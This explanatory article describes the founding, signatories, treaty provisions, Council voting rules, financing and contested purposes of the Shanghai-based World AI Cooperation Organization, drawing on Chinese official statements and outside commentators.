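# The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

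## From China's proposal to a signed treaty

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body for cooperation on artificial intelligence, with its seat in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and others followed within weeks. In November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Only China is known to have done so, so the agreement does not yet appear to be in force.

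China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims "to promote international cooperation and global governance on artificial intelligence". Its promoters want much of its work to be capacity building, meaning training, access to technology and joint research that help poorer countries build and use AI. Its name is easy to confuse with that of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual conference and exhibition in Shanghai. Chinese leaders proposed WAICO at the 2025 conference and announced it at the 2026 one, but WAIC has no member states.

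### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Under treaty law, the signing ceremony did not by itself establish WAICO or make the signatories members, but much of the reporting treats it as the organization's founding. Stan (2026) published *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* on the day of the ceremony. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the registry for German internet addresses, also used the word "founded" and counted WAICO's "members".

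A government that signs a treaty accepts its text and signals that it intends to join. If the treaty also requires ratification, as this one does, signing alone does not bind the state to its terms. The state ratifies the treaty by formally consenting to be bound, usually after its parliament or an equivalent body has approved it. The state then deposits a document recording that consent, called an instrument of ratification, with whoever keeps the treaty.

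A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Each treaty sets its own conditions, according to United Nations guidance on treaty practice. These usually include a minimum number of ratifications, so a state that has ratified may have to wait for others. The UN Watercourses Convention, which covers shared rivers, could take effect only on the ninetieth day after the thirty-fifth state had deposited its ratification or an equivalent instrument. Until then, the states that had ratified it were "contracting states" and not yet "parties", according to a commentary on the convention's *Article 36*.

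For WAICO the number is three, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, who cites Article 15 of the agreement. Magliveras also distinguishes "signatories" from "member states", and expects WAICO to begin work with only the states that have ratified. China's foreign ministry, however, described the 29 states that signed in July as "becoming founding members" by that act, so in Chinese statements a "founding member" is any state that has signed, whether or not it has ratified. A count of 38 founding members therefore measures political support, not how many states the treaty binds.

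### From a governance initiative to a proposed organization

The idea for WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for how states should develop and regulate AI, which China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed in 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, identifies two of those principles as the basis for WAICO. They are respect for national sovereignty in the deployment of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under a UN framework to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. China followed the initiative with an action plan on AI capacity building in 2024, but neither document set up an organization.

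That step came on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang opened that year's WAIC. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li argued that because global governance of AI was fragmented, countries needed to coordinate more closely to arrive at a framework and rules with broad consensus. He also spoke of risks, including deepfakes and AI systems' tendency to produce false statements, and called for agreement on how to balance development against security.

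CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), from China's state broadcaster, lists three broad aims that Li set out: universal and inclusive access to AI, collaborative innovation, and common governance. Under the first, China offered to share its experience and products with other countries, "especially those in the Global South", a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Under the second, it offered joint research and more open-source technology, meaning software and models that anyone may download and adapt. Li presented these as goals for AI as a whole, in the same speech in which he proposed the new organization. Neither state-media account gives a budget, membership rule or starting date for the organization.

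China was giving only "preliminary consideration" to Shanghai as the organization's seat, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On the same day, the conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan, an appeal to all parties to advance AI development and governance together. The plan was a conference document, not a treaty, and is separate from WAICO's charter. According to Fudan's account, participants, who included ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries, had "strong expectations" of the new body. The account does not identify any government that had undertaken to join.

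Xi raised the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University, this was the first time that China's top leader had formally raised it at a multilateral summit. Xi was more specific than Li Qiang had been, saying that WAICO would supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. Magliveras finds the same three areas among the organization's functions in Article 3 of the agreement, and a Chinese planning official listed them again in November 2026. Only six of APEC's 21 members are on the known list of signatories: China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei.

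### The signing

Chinese officials said preparations for the organization had sped up at a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026 about a government white paper on global governance. CGTN (2026) described the organization as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. In a notice published the same day, Fudan looked ahead to the July conference and predicted only that preparations would "continue to move forward", but a treaty was ready to sign a month later.

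The ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days short of a year after Li Qiang's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other signatories included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian presidency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended. Some accounts get the details wrong. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026), for example, dates the ceremony to 17 July and reports that 29 heads of state and government signed, whereas the foreign ministry's account gives 16 July and lists ministers and officials as the signatories.

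Xi announced the creation of WAICO on 17 July, at the opening of that year's WAIC, and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to the Xinhua news agency's report *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026). The public could not yet check that description against the treaty. Hárs, an international lawyer in Budapest, wrote on 18 July that the founding document had circulated only among the invited states. By 24 August, Magliveras was citing it article by article.

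Eight more states signed at the end of the month. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, a chargé d'affaires (an ambassador's stand-in) signed for Vietnam, and ambassadors signed for the rest. SESEC describes the eight as "acceding", but accession ordinarily means joining a treaty without having signed it, and the ministry reported that all eight signed.

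### Who has signed, and who has not

SESEC's list gives 37 signatories. The table keeps its regional grouping, which places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
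| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Official Chinese counts are one higher. An official of the state planning agency put the number of founding members at 38 on 3 November, and the foreign ministry gave the same figure on 9 November. DENIC's bulletin already had the total at 38 by the end of August, which suggests that one more government signed during that month. None of the three named the additional state, and its identity remains unclear.

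The signatories are concentrated in certain regions and blocs. Every Central Asian state except Turkmenistan signed in July, as Hárs observes, and so did Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, all the original members of the BRICS group of emerging economies except India. Southeast Asia is also well represented. Hárs wrote on 18 July that every member of the regional association ASEAN except Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines had joined, but Vietnam and Brunei did not sign until 31 July. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African. Hárs thought that a surprisingly low number out of 55 states, given China's influence on the continent. Three more African governments have signed since.

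The list includes none of the rich democracies that lead in AI outside China. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and every member of the European Union are missing. Several of the most populous developing countries are also missing, including India, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico. The unnamed 38th signatory could be one of these countries.

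A country's absence from the list of signatories does not mean that it refused to join. Hárs offers reasons for several absences, such as India's hostility to China and Washington's dislike of AI regulation, but infers them from each country's general policy, not from government statements about WAICO. Thailand was not among the 29 states that signed on 16 July, yet its prime minister spoke at the opening of WAIC the next day and, with the other speakers, expressed confidence in WAICO's future role, according to the Xinhua report. Hárs calls Thailand's absence "somewhat of a mystery".

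SESEC reports an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the group's 37 states cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but it gives no country figures to support this. The territory claim is somewhat plausible, since the group includes Russia, China and Brazil, which are among the world's largest countries. The population claim looks high, because India and the United States, the most and third most populous countries, are outside the group. Until a calculation is published, the estimate is better treated as a promoter's rough figure than as a measurement.

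### The seat in Shanghai

Shanghai was at first a preliminary choice for the headquarters, but within the year it was written into the treaty. On the night of 16 July, the foreign ministry said that the agreement itself specifies Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, still described the headquarters as "planned" for the city the next day. SESEC sees a pattern in the location, because Beijing is home to the World Data Organization, another recent Chinese-backed body. In SESEC's reading, Beijing becomes the political centre for data governance and Shanghai the more international centre for AI.

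Besides naming a host city, an international organization usually concludes a host-country agreement, a separate treaty with the host government covering premises, legal immunities and the status of foreign staff. The ministry did not mention those arrangements in its statements on the signing and the ratification.

### Ratification

China moved first, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises the legislature's powers between its annual sessions, decided on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement that the government's representative had signed in July. The one-sentence decision, which the newspaper Beijing Daily reproduced in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), completes the domestic step. It does not mention the deposit of an instrument, the act by which a ratification normally starts to count toward a treaty's threshold.

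Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, presented the vote as proof of China's commitment as initiator and host country. The Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) quotes him as saying that China had taken the lead in ratifying and hoped more countries would join. He did not name any other country that had ratified.

Chinese officials were still describing WAICO as a work in progress that month. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at China's National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said that China was pushing to bring the organization into actual operation, according to Yicai's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026). Guo repeated the point on the 9th, after the vote. Two more ratifications would meet the treaty's threshold. There are at least 36 other signatories, so China does not need many of them to act quickly.

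## What the founding agreement sets up, and who leads it

The founding agreement provides for a small institution with a broad remit. Every member state will have a seat on the Council, which will make decisions for a permanent staff, the Secretariat, to carry out. The Council can vote when members fail to agree. It can also charge members annual dues and accept money from companies. Magliveras, who goes through the agreement article by article, mentions no power to inspect AI systems or punish member states. Nobody appears to hold office in the organization yet.

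### Purposes and functions

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all; to expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment; to narrow the gap between countries with and without access to AI; and to address AI's risks collectively while promoting safe and ethical systems.

Article 3 adds six functions:

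- build a platform that matches supply and demand for AI among member states
- strengthen international cooperation on capacity building
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and promote interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together)
- strengthen scientific cooperation and encourage joint work on open-source AI
- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
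- cooperate with other international organizations

Magliveras remarks that the functions arguably overlap with the purposes, but the match is uneven. Two functions, the matching platform and capacity building, are largely devoted to widening access to AI. No function deals specifically with risk, although Article 2 makes it one of the four purposes. The list doesn't include testing models, reporting accidents or assessing dangers. Members could still take up such work as part of coordinating governance rules and standards, if enough of them wanted to.

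The priorities that China announced after the signing have the same emphasis. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) lists three, none of them specifically about safety. Capacity building will come first. WAICO will also match countries' needs with other countries' resources, so that a government looking for a crop-forecasting system, for example, might find a partner in another member state. Finally, it will support the UN's role and development goals.

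The wording on standards is also modest. In Magliveras's account, Article 3 only has WAICO align and coordinate technical standards and promote interoperability, so members could discuss a common standard and still keep their own. RCC's summary uses stronger terms, "harmonizing" standards and "ensuring" interoperability, which suggest that WAICO can decide what the standards are.

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, a restriction that does not appear in Article 2, so autonomous weapons are outside its remit. General-purpose models are harder to classify because a hospital and an army can both use them, and Magliveras reports no test for separating civilian from military work.

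### The Council and the Secretariat

Article 5 creates only two organs, the Council and the Secretariat. Many international organizations also have an executive board, a smaller group of states that supervises the staff between meetings of the full membership. WAICO will start without one, although Articles 5 and 6 allow the Council to set up subsidiary bodies as needed. Unless the Council does so, the Secretariat may have considerable freedom between plenary sessions.

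The agreement leaves much of the detail to the Council. It gives no details about the chairperson's powers, which Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to define. The Council must also adopt financial regulations and set the scale of dues. Its first meetings will therefore shape the organization more than an ordinary annual session would.

### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, the Council takes decisions at plenary sessions, which require a quorum of two-thirds of all member states. Members first seek consensus. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

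Both thresholds are minimums, so fractions round up. Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so the quorum is 20. If exactly 20 members attend and all vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is just short of two-thirds.

His example of a three-member Council has the same error. He correctly puts the quorum at two, then writes that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. One vote out of two is only half, so both members would have to agree. A single vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, because such voting rules normally count an abstaining state as present but not voting.

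The table gives the corrected figures, assuming one vote for each member and no abstentions.

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

At a poorly attended meeting, the Council could therefore make a decision with the support of fewer than half the members (14 of 29 states, or 18 of 38). Abstentions would lower the number further. If 20 states attended and five abstained, ten votes would be enough.

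In a Council of 38, any 13 states could block a proposal, either by voting against it when everyone attends or by staying away so that the meeting lacks a quorum. Magliveras describes no veto for any state, including China, and no time limit on the search for consensus. A determined minority could ask for more talks, so much may depend on who decides that the search has failed.

### The three-ratification rule

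The three-member example matters because, under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Russia has now followed China in approving it. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government decree accepting the agreement, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

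The decree appeared on Russia's official legal portal on 18 November 2026 and instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). This suggests that China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty. Once China and Russia have completed these formalities, the agreement would need only one more state to enter into force.

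Magliveras warns that a Council of three could turn WAICO into a "bilateral arrangement", which would defeat the purpose of creating an international organization. Correcting his arithmetic weakens the warning but does not refute it. If the three members were China, Russia and one other state, China and Russia would form a quorum by themselves, and could make decisions when the third state was absent or outvote it when it attended.

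Each new member would reduce that danger. With four members, three would have to attend, so two states could no longer hold a valid meeting alone. With five, the quorum would be four and a decision would need at least three votes. Two states could then carry a proposal only if others abstained. The risk of a bilateral WAICO is therefore greatest between the third and fifth ratifications.

Even a short period could have lasting effects, because the first members could adopt the rules of procedure and the scale of dues before most signatories had a vote. A larger Council could presumably revise both later. The first members could instead postpone important decisions until more states had ratified. China has a political reason to wait, since it presents WAICO as a body for the Global South, and decisions by two or three governments would not support that description.

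Magliveras acknowledges that the low threshold has the advantage of letting work begin early. If the agreement had required 20 ratifications, work would have had to wait for the slowest parliament among the first 20 states. But he thinks WAICO's future will be "in the balance" if the number of members does not rise substantially after it begins work.

### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. States that did not sign the agreement can join by accession with the Council's approval. Magliveras does not mention a separate voting rule for admissions. If Article 7's voting rule applies, no single member of a large Council could block a country that most of the others wanted to admit. If only two members of a three-member Council were present, either could block an admission.

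Article 17 allows a member to leave by giving written notice and setting a date at least a year ahead. Withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already arisen, so the member would still have to pay any dues it owed.

Magliveras expects some members to consider leaving if few others join. Their departure would not necessarily end the organization, even if fewer than three members remained. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules on treaties, a treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless its terms provide otherwise.

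### Who pays

WAICO's members will pay annual dues under Article 9. The Council will set each state's dues according to its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider a state's level of development and capacity to pay.

In the UPU, a member's class determines how many units it contributes to the budget. To illustrate such a system with invented numbers, suppose that WAICO's budget is $10 million and its members hold 100 units. Each unit costs $100,000, so a state with 20 units pays $2 million. If states holding half the units have not ratified, the price of a unit doubles, unless the Council cuts the budget or finds money elsewhere. Slow ratification could therefore make membership more expensive for the states that join first.

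Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model. One practical advantage is that almost every country already belongs to the UPU and has a class, so WAICO's members don't have to negotiate a new scale. But the UPU designed its classes to pay for postal cooperation, and they may be a poor guide to what a country can afford, or should pay, for work on AI. The Council has discretion to consider a country's development and capacity to pay, which would let it correct the worst mismatches.

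Article 9 also allows contributions from governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and other entities. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort or restrict WAICO's purposes or functions. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. If the word also covers members, a wealthy state could fund far more of the organization than its dues alone would. He reports no limit on the size of contributions and no duty to publish them, though the financial regulations could add both.

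WAICO can also raise money through "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that it may sell services to member states, non-members and other organizations. The UPU likewise combines members' dues with fees for services and voluntary contributions. Such income could make up for a small membership in WAICO, but it would also give the Secretariat a reason to prefer projects that bring in revenue.

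### Inspection, sanctions and binding rules

Magliveras's account mentions no inspections of AI laboratories or models, no sanctions for members that ignore a decision and no binding safety rules. This doesn't prove that the agreement lacks them, but he discusses at some length whether WAICO could produce binding law, and a provision for inspections or penalties would have been central to that discussion.

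Official Chinese descriptions also suggest that WAICO is unlikely to have such powers. Sun and Zhou report that it is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. Members also remain free to cooperate with third parties. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but it would be odd to give this assurance about an organization that could inspect laboratories.

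Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But an international organization can ordinarily bind its members only where they have given it that power, and he identifies no article that gives the Council such power over national AI policy. The functions in Article 3 concern coordination and consensus. Without that power, states would have to accept any binding safety standard separately.

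Magliveras describes neither voting rights for companies nor a compensation fund, both of which early commentators said WAICO would have. Companies may give money under Article 9, but only states can be members under Article 10, and only members vote in the Council. The Council could perhaps give companies a role in a subsidiary body, but that would not give them a vote in the Council itself. The funding provisions he describes cover how WAICO raises money, and he mentions no fund from which anyone could claim compensation.

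### Who leads it

The Council will elect WAICO's chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". That phrase encourages members to share the post among regions, but it does not by itself require rotation or exclude the host country. The Council cannot hold the election until the agreement is in force and the first members have met.

The head of the Secretariat may be the more influential figure, since that person will run the organization from day to day. Magliveras does not describe how the head is chosen or how long the term lasts. Election by the Council would give every member a say, whereas appointment by the host government would give China direct control over the staff.

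No secretary-general, interim head or preparatory office appears to have been announced by November 2026. Cao and Sun report that when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun discussed China's ratification on 9 November, he mentioned preparations to establish the organization but did not name anyone in charge of them. Some treaties set up a preparatory commission to draft rules and hire the first staff before the treaty enters into force. For WAICO, Sun and Zhou report only that China will work with the other founding members to start operations as soon as possible.

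The officials most closely associated with WAICO have acted for the Chinese government and do not hold posts in the organization. Li Qiang proposed it, Xi Jinping announced its creation and Wang Yi signed the agreement for China. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin witnessed later signatures, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

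## Whose interests it serves

Chinese officials have done nearly all the public work on WAICO so far. Observers disagree about who will benefit from it. China and some other signatories say that it will give developing countries access to AI and a say in its rules. Critics expect it to make state control of information more respectable. Sceptics think it mostly puts a common name on projects that China already runs with individual countries. More than one of these views could be right. For example, a course for foreign officials might teach useful skills and promote Chinese ideas about censorship, and China might have offered it even without WAICO.

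### Access to AI and a say in its rules

Xi Jinping set out China's case in his speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Li reports that he warned against creating a "new historical injustice" in AI and called for helping the Global South build its capacity. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to US export controls on advanced technology.

*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily, argues that developing countries have far too little representation in AI governance and that WAICO gives them a permanent way to take part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said at the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

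Many governments want help building AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese-led UN resolution on the subject in 2024, according to the Guangming Daily commentary. But only 38 countries have signed WAICO's agreement, so at least a hundred of the co-sponsors have not. Those governments may want help, but not from WAICO.

The promised voice is also limited. The Council appears to have no power over national AI policy, and the United States has not signed. A seat on the Council would give Kenya a say in what WAICO does, but not in how OpenAI, or even Alibaba, trains its models.

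### Why other governments signed

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, Xinhua reports. He offered to host a WAICO regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global, and proposed closer digital links with China under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

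Three weeks before signing the WAICO agreement, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and computing capacity. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, describes what each side offers. The United States can offer investment and has many of the leading AI and chip companies, and it wants Kazakh minerals. China is a neighbour and a leading trading partner, and it offers countries without their own technology broader access to Chinese technology. According to *Experts* (2026), in The Astana Times, Kazakhstan has tried for decades to work with competing powers without depending on any of them. Tokayev's support for WAICO is therefore good evidence that Kazakhstan wants Chinese technology alongside American technology, but it does little to show that Kazakhstan prefers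 Chinese rules.

Serbia's government also gave practical reasons. On 25 June, when it approved the plan to join, it said membership would advance scientific and technological cooperation, knowledge exchange, and joint research and innovation projects, according to *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) by the Serbian news agency Tanjug. Tanjug mentions no ambition to shape global rules. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power, Caixin Global reports.

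Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya signed too, and all four have substantial ties with Western countries. Their signatures alone do not show whether they want technology, influence, good relations with China or some mix of these.

### The human rights objection

Michael Caster, who heads the Global China Program at the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, sees a danger that these governments do not mention. Chinese officials hold that each state should govern its own digital networks and technology as it sees fit. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Caster argues that in practice this principle frees governments from international human rights law and means "deference to state control of information".

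In his view, WAICO doesn't need binding rules to spread that approach. Its staff could bring officials together, train them, coordinate research and set technical standards, and these activities gradually shape what people accept as best practice. For example, if a WAICO course presents a system for filtering online speech as ordinary safety equipment, an official who attends may later buy a similar system or write one into a national standard, even though no treaty requires it.

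Chinese diplomats do use the language that worries Caster. In a position paper for a UN meeting on digital security in July 2026, they wrote that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths of technological development, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun applied the idea to capacity building in October. He said every country has the right to the basic capabilities it needs to develop AI independently, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

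Guo's argument will appeal to governments that worry about depending on foreign suppliers, but it doesn't address Caster's concern. Guo defends a state's freedom from other states, while Caster worries about citizens' freedom from their own state, which a sovereign government can still deny. Still, the same sovereignty would protect a member that chose strong privacy laws and free-speech protections, and Caster identifies no article of the founding agreement that would prevent this. His evidence comes from China's wider diplomacy, because WAICO has no courses or standards to examine yet. He describes China's bid to lead AI governance as "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

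Caster's claim that China is building institutions of its own is easier to support. The World Data Organization in Beijing preceded WAICO, and SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to create an alternative to existing rules. Two new organizations on related subjects, both headquartered in China, look like parts of a plan. But China could want to host institutions for prestige or trade, and SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. The data organization is older, so its record may provide the first clues. If participants from other countries set its priorities and choose its projects, Caster's prediction for WAICO would be less convincing.

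### How Washington and Brussels have reacted

The best evidence of the US government's view is a draft letter from State Department officials to the 35 governments that signed a US statement on AI cooperation in June. The department had not sent the letter when the press obtained it, and The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on it in August 2026. The officials wrote that a commitment to Pax Silica was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft names neither China nor WAICO, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that a trusted partner could hardly also join "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". The State Department declined to comment.

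Reuters reported only that officials were preparing to tell countries to choose a side. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, restated this as a claim that the United States was already "pressuring dozens of countries". It quoted observers who called the demand coercive and expected it to split AI supply chains. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicizing technology would hold back AI and serve nobody's interests.

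Washington's complaint differs from Caster's. In the passages Reuters quotes, US officials object to divided loyalty, not to censorship or surveillance. They would presumably still call WAICO "duplicative" if it had excellent human rights safeguards.

When Radio Free Europe asked the US State Department about Serbia's wider AI ties with China, the department replied that Serbia's future economic opportunities would depend on the political decisions and partners it chooses today, according to Katić in *'Budućnost' Srbije na testu*. Decode39's *Washington's warning to Rome* describes the department's concerns about commercial deals around the World AI Conference (WAIC) and their effects in Italy.

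The European Union's view of WAICO is harder to establish. Katić reports a warning from the EU side that closer links with Chinese technology complicate Serbia's efforts to meet EU requirements. The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo reports in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026) that in October China invited the European Commission to join WAICO. Zerkalo relies on the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, which cited unnamed sources. The Commission reportedly told national experts about the offer, but Zerkalo does not mention a reply.

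Accepting would be awkward because the Commission has signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU. It would also raise a legal problem, because WAICO admits only states as members. Observer status might be possible, since WAICO's Council may grant it to intergovernmental organizations, according to SESEC.

Europeans can discuss AI standards with China outside the organization. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee on AI, gave a keynote at a standards forum during WAIC in July. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies behind the committee, presented his visit as a way to strengthen engagement with China.

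### A container for existing projects

In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, describes WAICO as mostly "an institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally". She thinks it may be a mistake to start by viewing it mainly as a body for setting norms. She adds that WAICO's vagueness fits the way China has announced other initiatives in recent years.

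Serbia did not need WAICO to obtain Chinese technology. Its government signed a memorandum on AI cooperation with China in Beijing on 25 May 2026, seven weeks before the WAICO ceremony. On that visit, President Aleksandar Vučić signed more than 20 agreements with Xi, including a $1.1 billion Chinese investment package that covers AI infrastructure and robotics, according to The Next Web's *Vučić flew to Beijing for a $1.1bn Chinese investment, while Belgrade burned*. Chinese companies were already well established in the country. German Marshall Fund's *Deep Down in the Stack* finds them at many levels of Serbia's technology, including Huawei, which is a partner of the country's largest internet provider, a state-owned company. WAICO could still add the joint research that Serbia's government hopes for.

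Blablová nevertheless expects China to gain from WAICO. It could bring China more partners and open channels for the use of Chinese AI abroad. Norms might then spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. For example, a health ministry that builds an advice service on a Chinese model also adopts the developer's choices about which questions to refuse and how to treat politically sensitive subjects. The ministry can retrain the model to change some of these choices if it has the money and skilled staff. Otherwise they remain, and later services may have to be compatible with the first.

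Chinese models are already spreading without WAICO. ChinaTechNews, citing figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026. Downloads are a rough measure because one developer or automated system can download the same model many times, but the difference is very large.

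Blablová and Caster therefore disagree less about the possible result than about how it would happen. Caster would look for Chinese influence in WAICO's meetings, courses and standards. On Blablová's account, a researcher who studied only those could miss most of the influence, because it would come through the products that members use.

She also thinks WAICO could make widely used models safer by encouraging more rigorous testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. But safety testing isn't among the priorities China has announced for WAICO so far.

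### The economics of free models

In the same CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, explains why China's offer is attractive and why it may not last. The leading American companies mostly charge for access to closed models. Many Chinese companies instead release open-weight models. Anyone may download the parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and run or adapt the model on their own machines. For a poor country, a cheap model that is nearly as good as the best may be the better choice. China's leaders hope that such choices will make Chinese models the global default and weaken their American rivals' pricing power.

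On this account, the offer is a commercial strategy as well as a form of aid. The countries that receive it can still benefit from a price war, whatever the companies' motives.

García Herrero argues that a company struggles to profit from something it gives away. If a laboratory spends $100 million training a model and then releases the parameters, competitors can offer the same model without paying for the training, so they push the price down towards the cost of running it. The laboratory has little chance of recovering its $100 million. García Herrero notes that Chinese AI companies with technical breakthroughs have remained unattractive to investors, and she doubts that they can keep competing if these conditions persist.

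Governments that rely on such models could then keep the versions they had already downloaded, but a company short of money might stop releasing better ones. The Chinese state might also limit the supply. Haidar noted in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to some of China's leading models, a month after Xi had promoted Chinese open-weight technology in Shanghai. If WAICO is to guarantee access to AI, its members will need more than Chinese companies' current willingness to release their models.

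### What China has promised and what WAICO has done

Xi made three specific pledges in his July speech, according to Li. China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would set up AI application cooperation centres with six groupings: BRICS, ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and CELAC, which brings together Latin American and Caribbean countries. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

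All three are promises by China. Xi made them in the speech that announced WAICO, but Li's report describes no role for the organization in funding them or carrying them out, and no requirement that countries join it to benefit. India belongs to BRICS and Thailand to ASEAN, so both could presumably benefit from a cooperation centre, although neither is on the known list of signatories. China could deliver all three even if WAICO did not exist, which supports Blablová's view.

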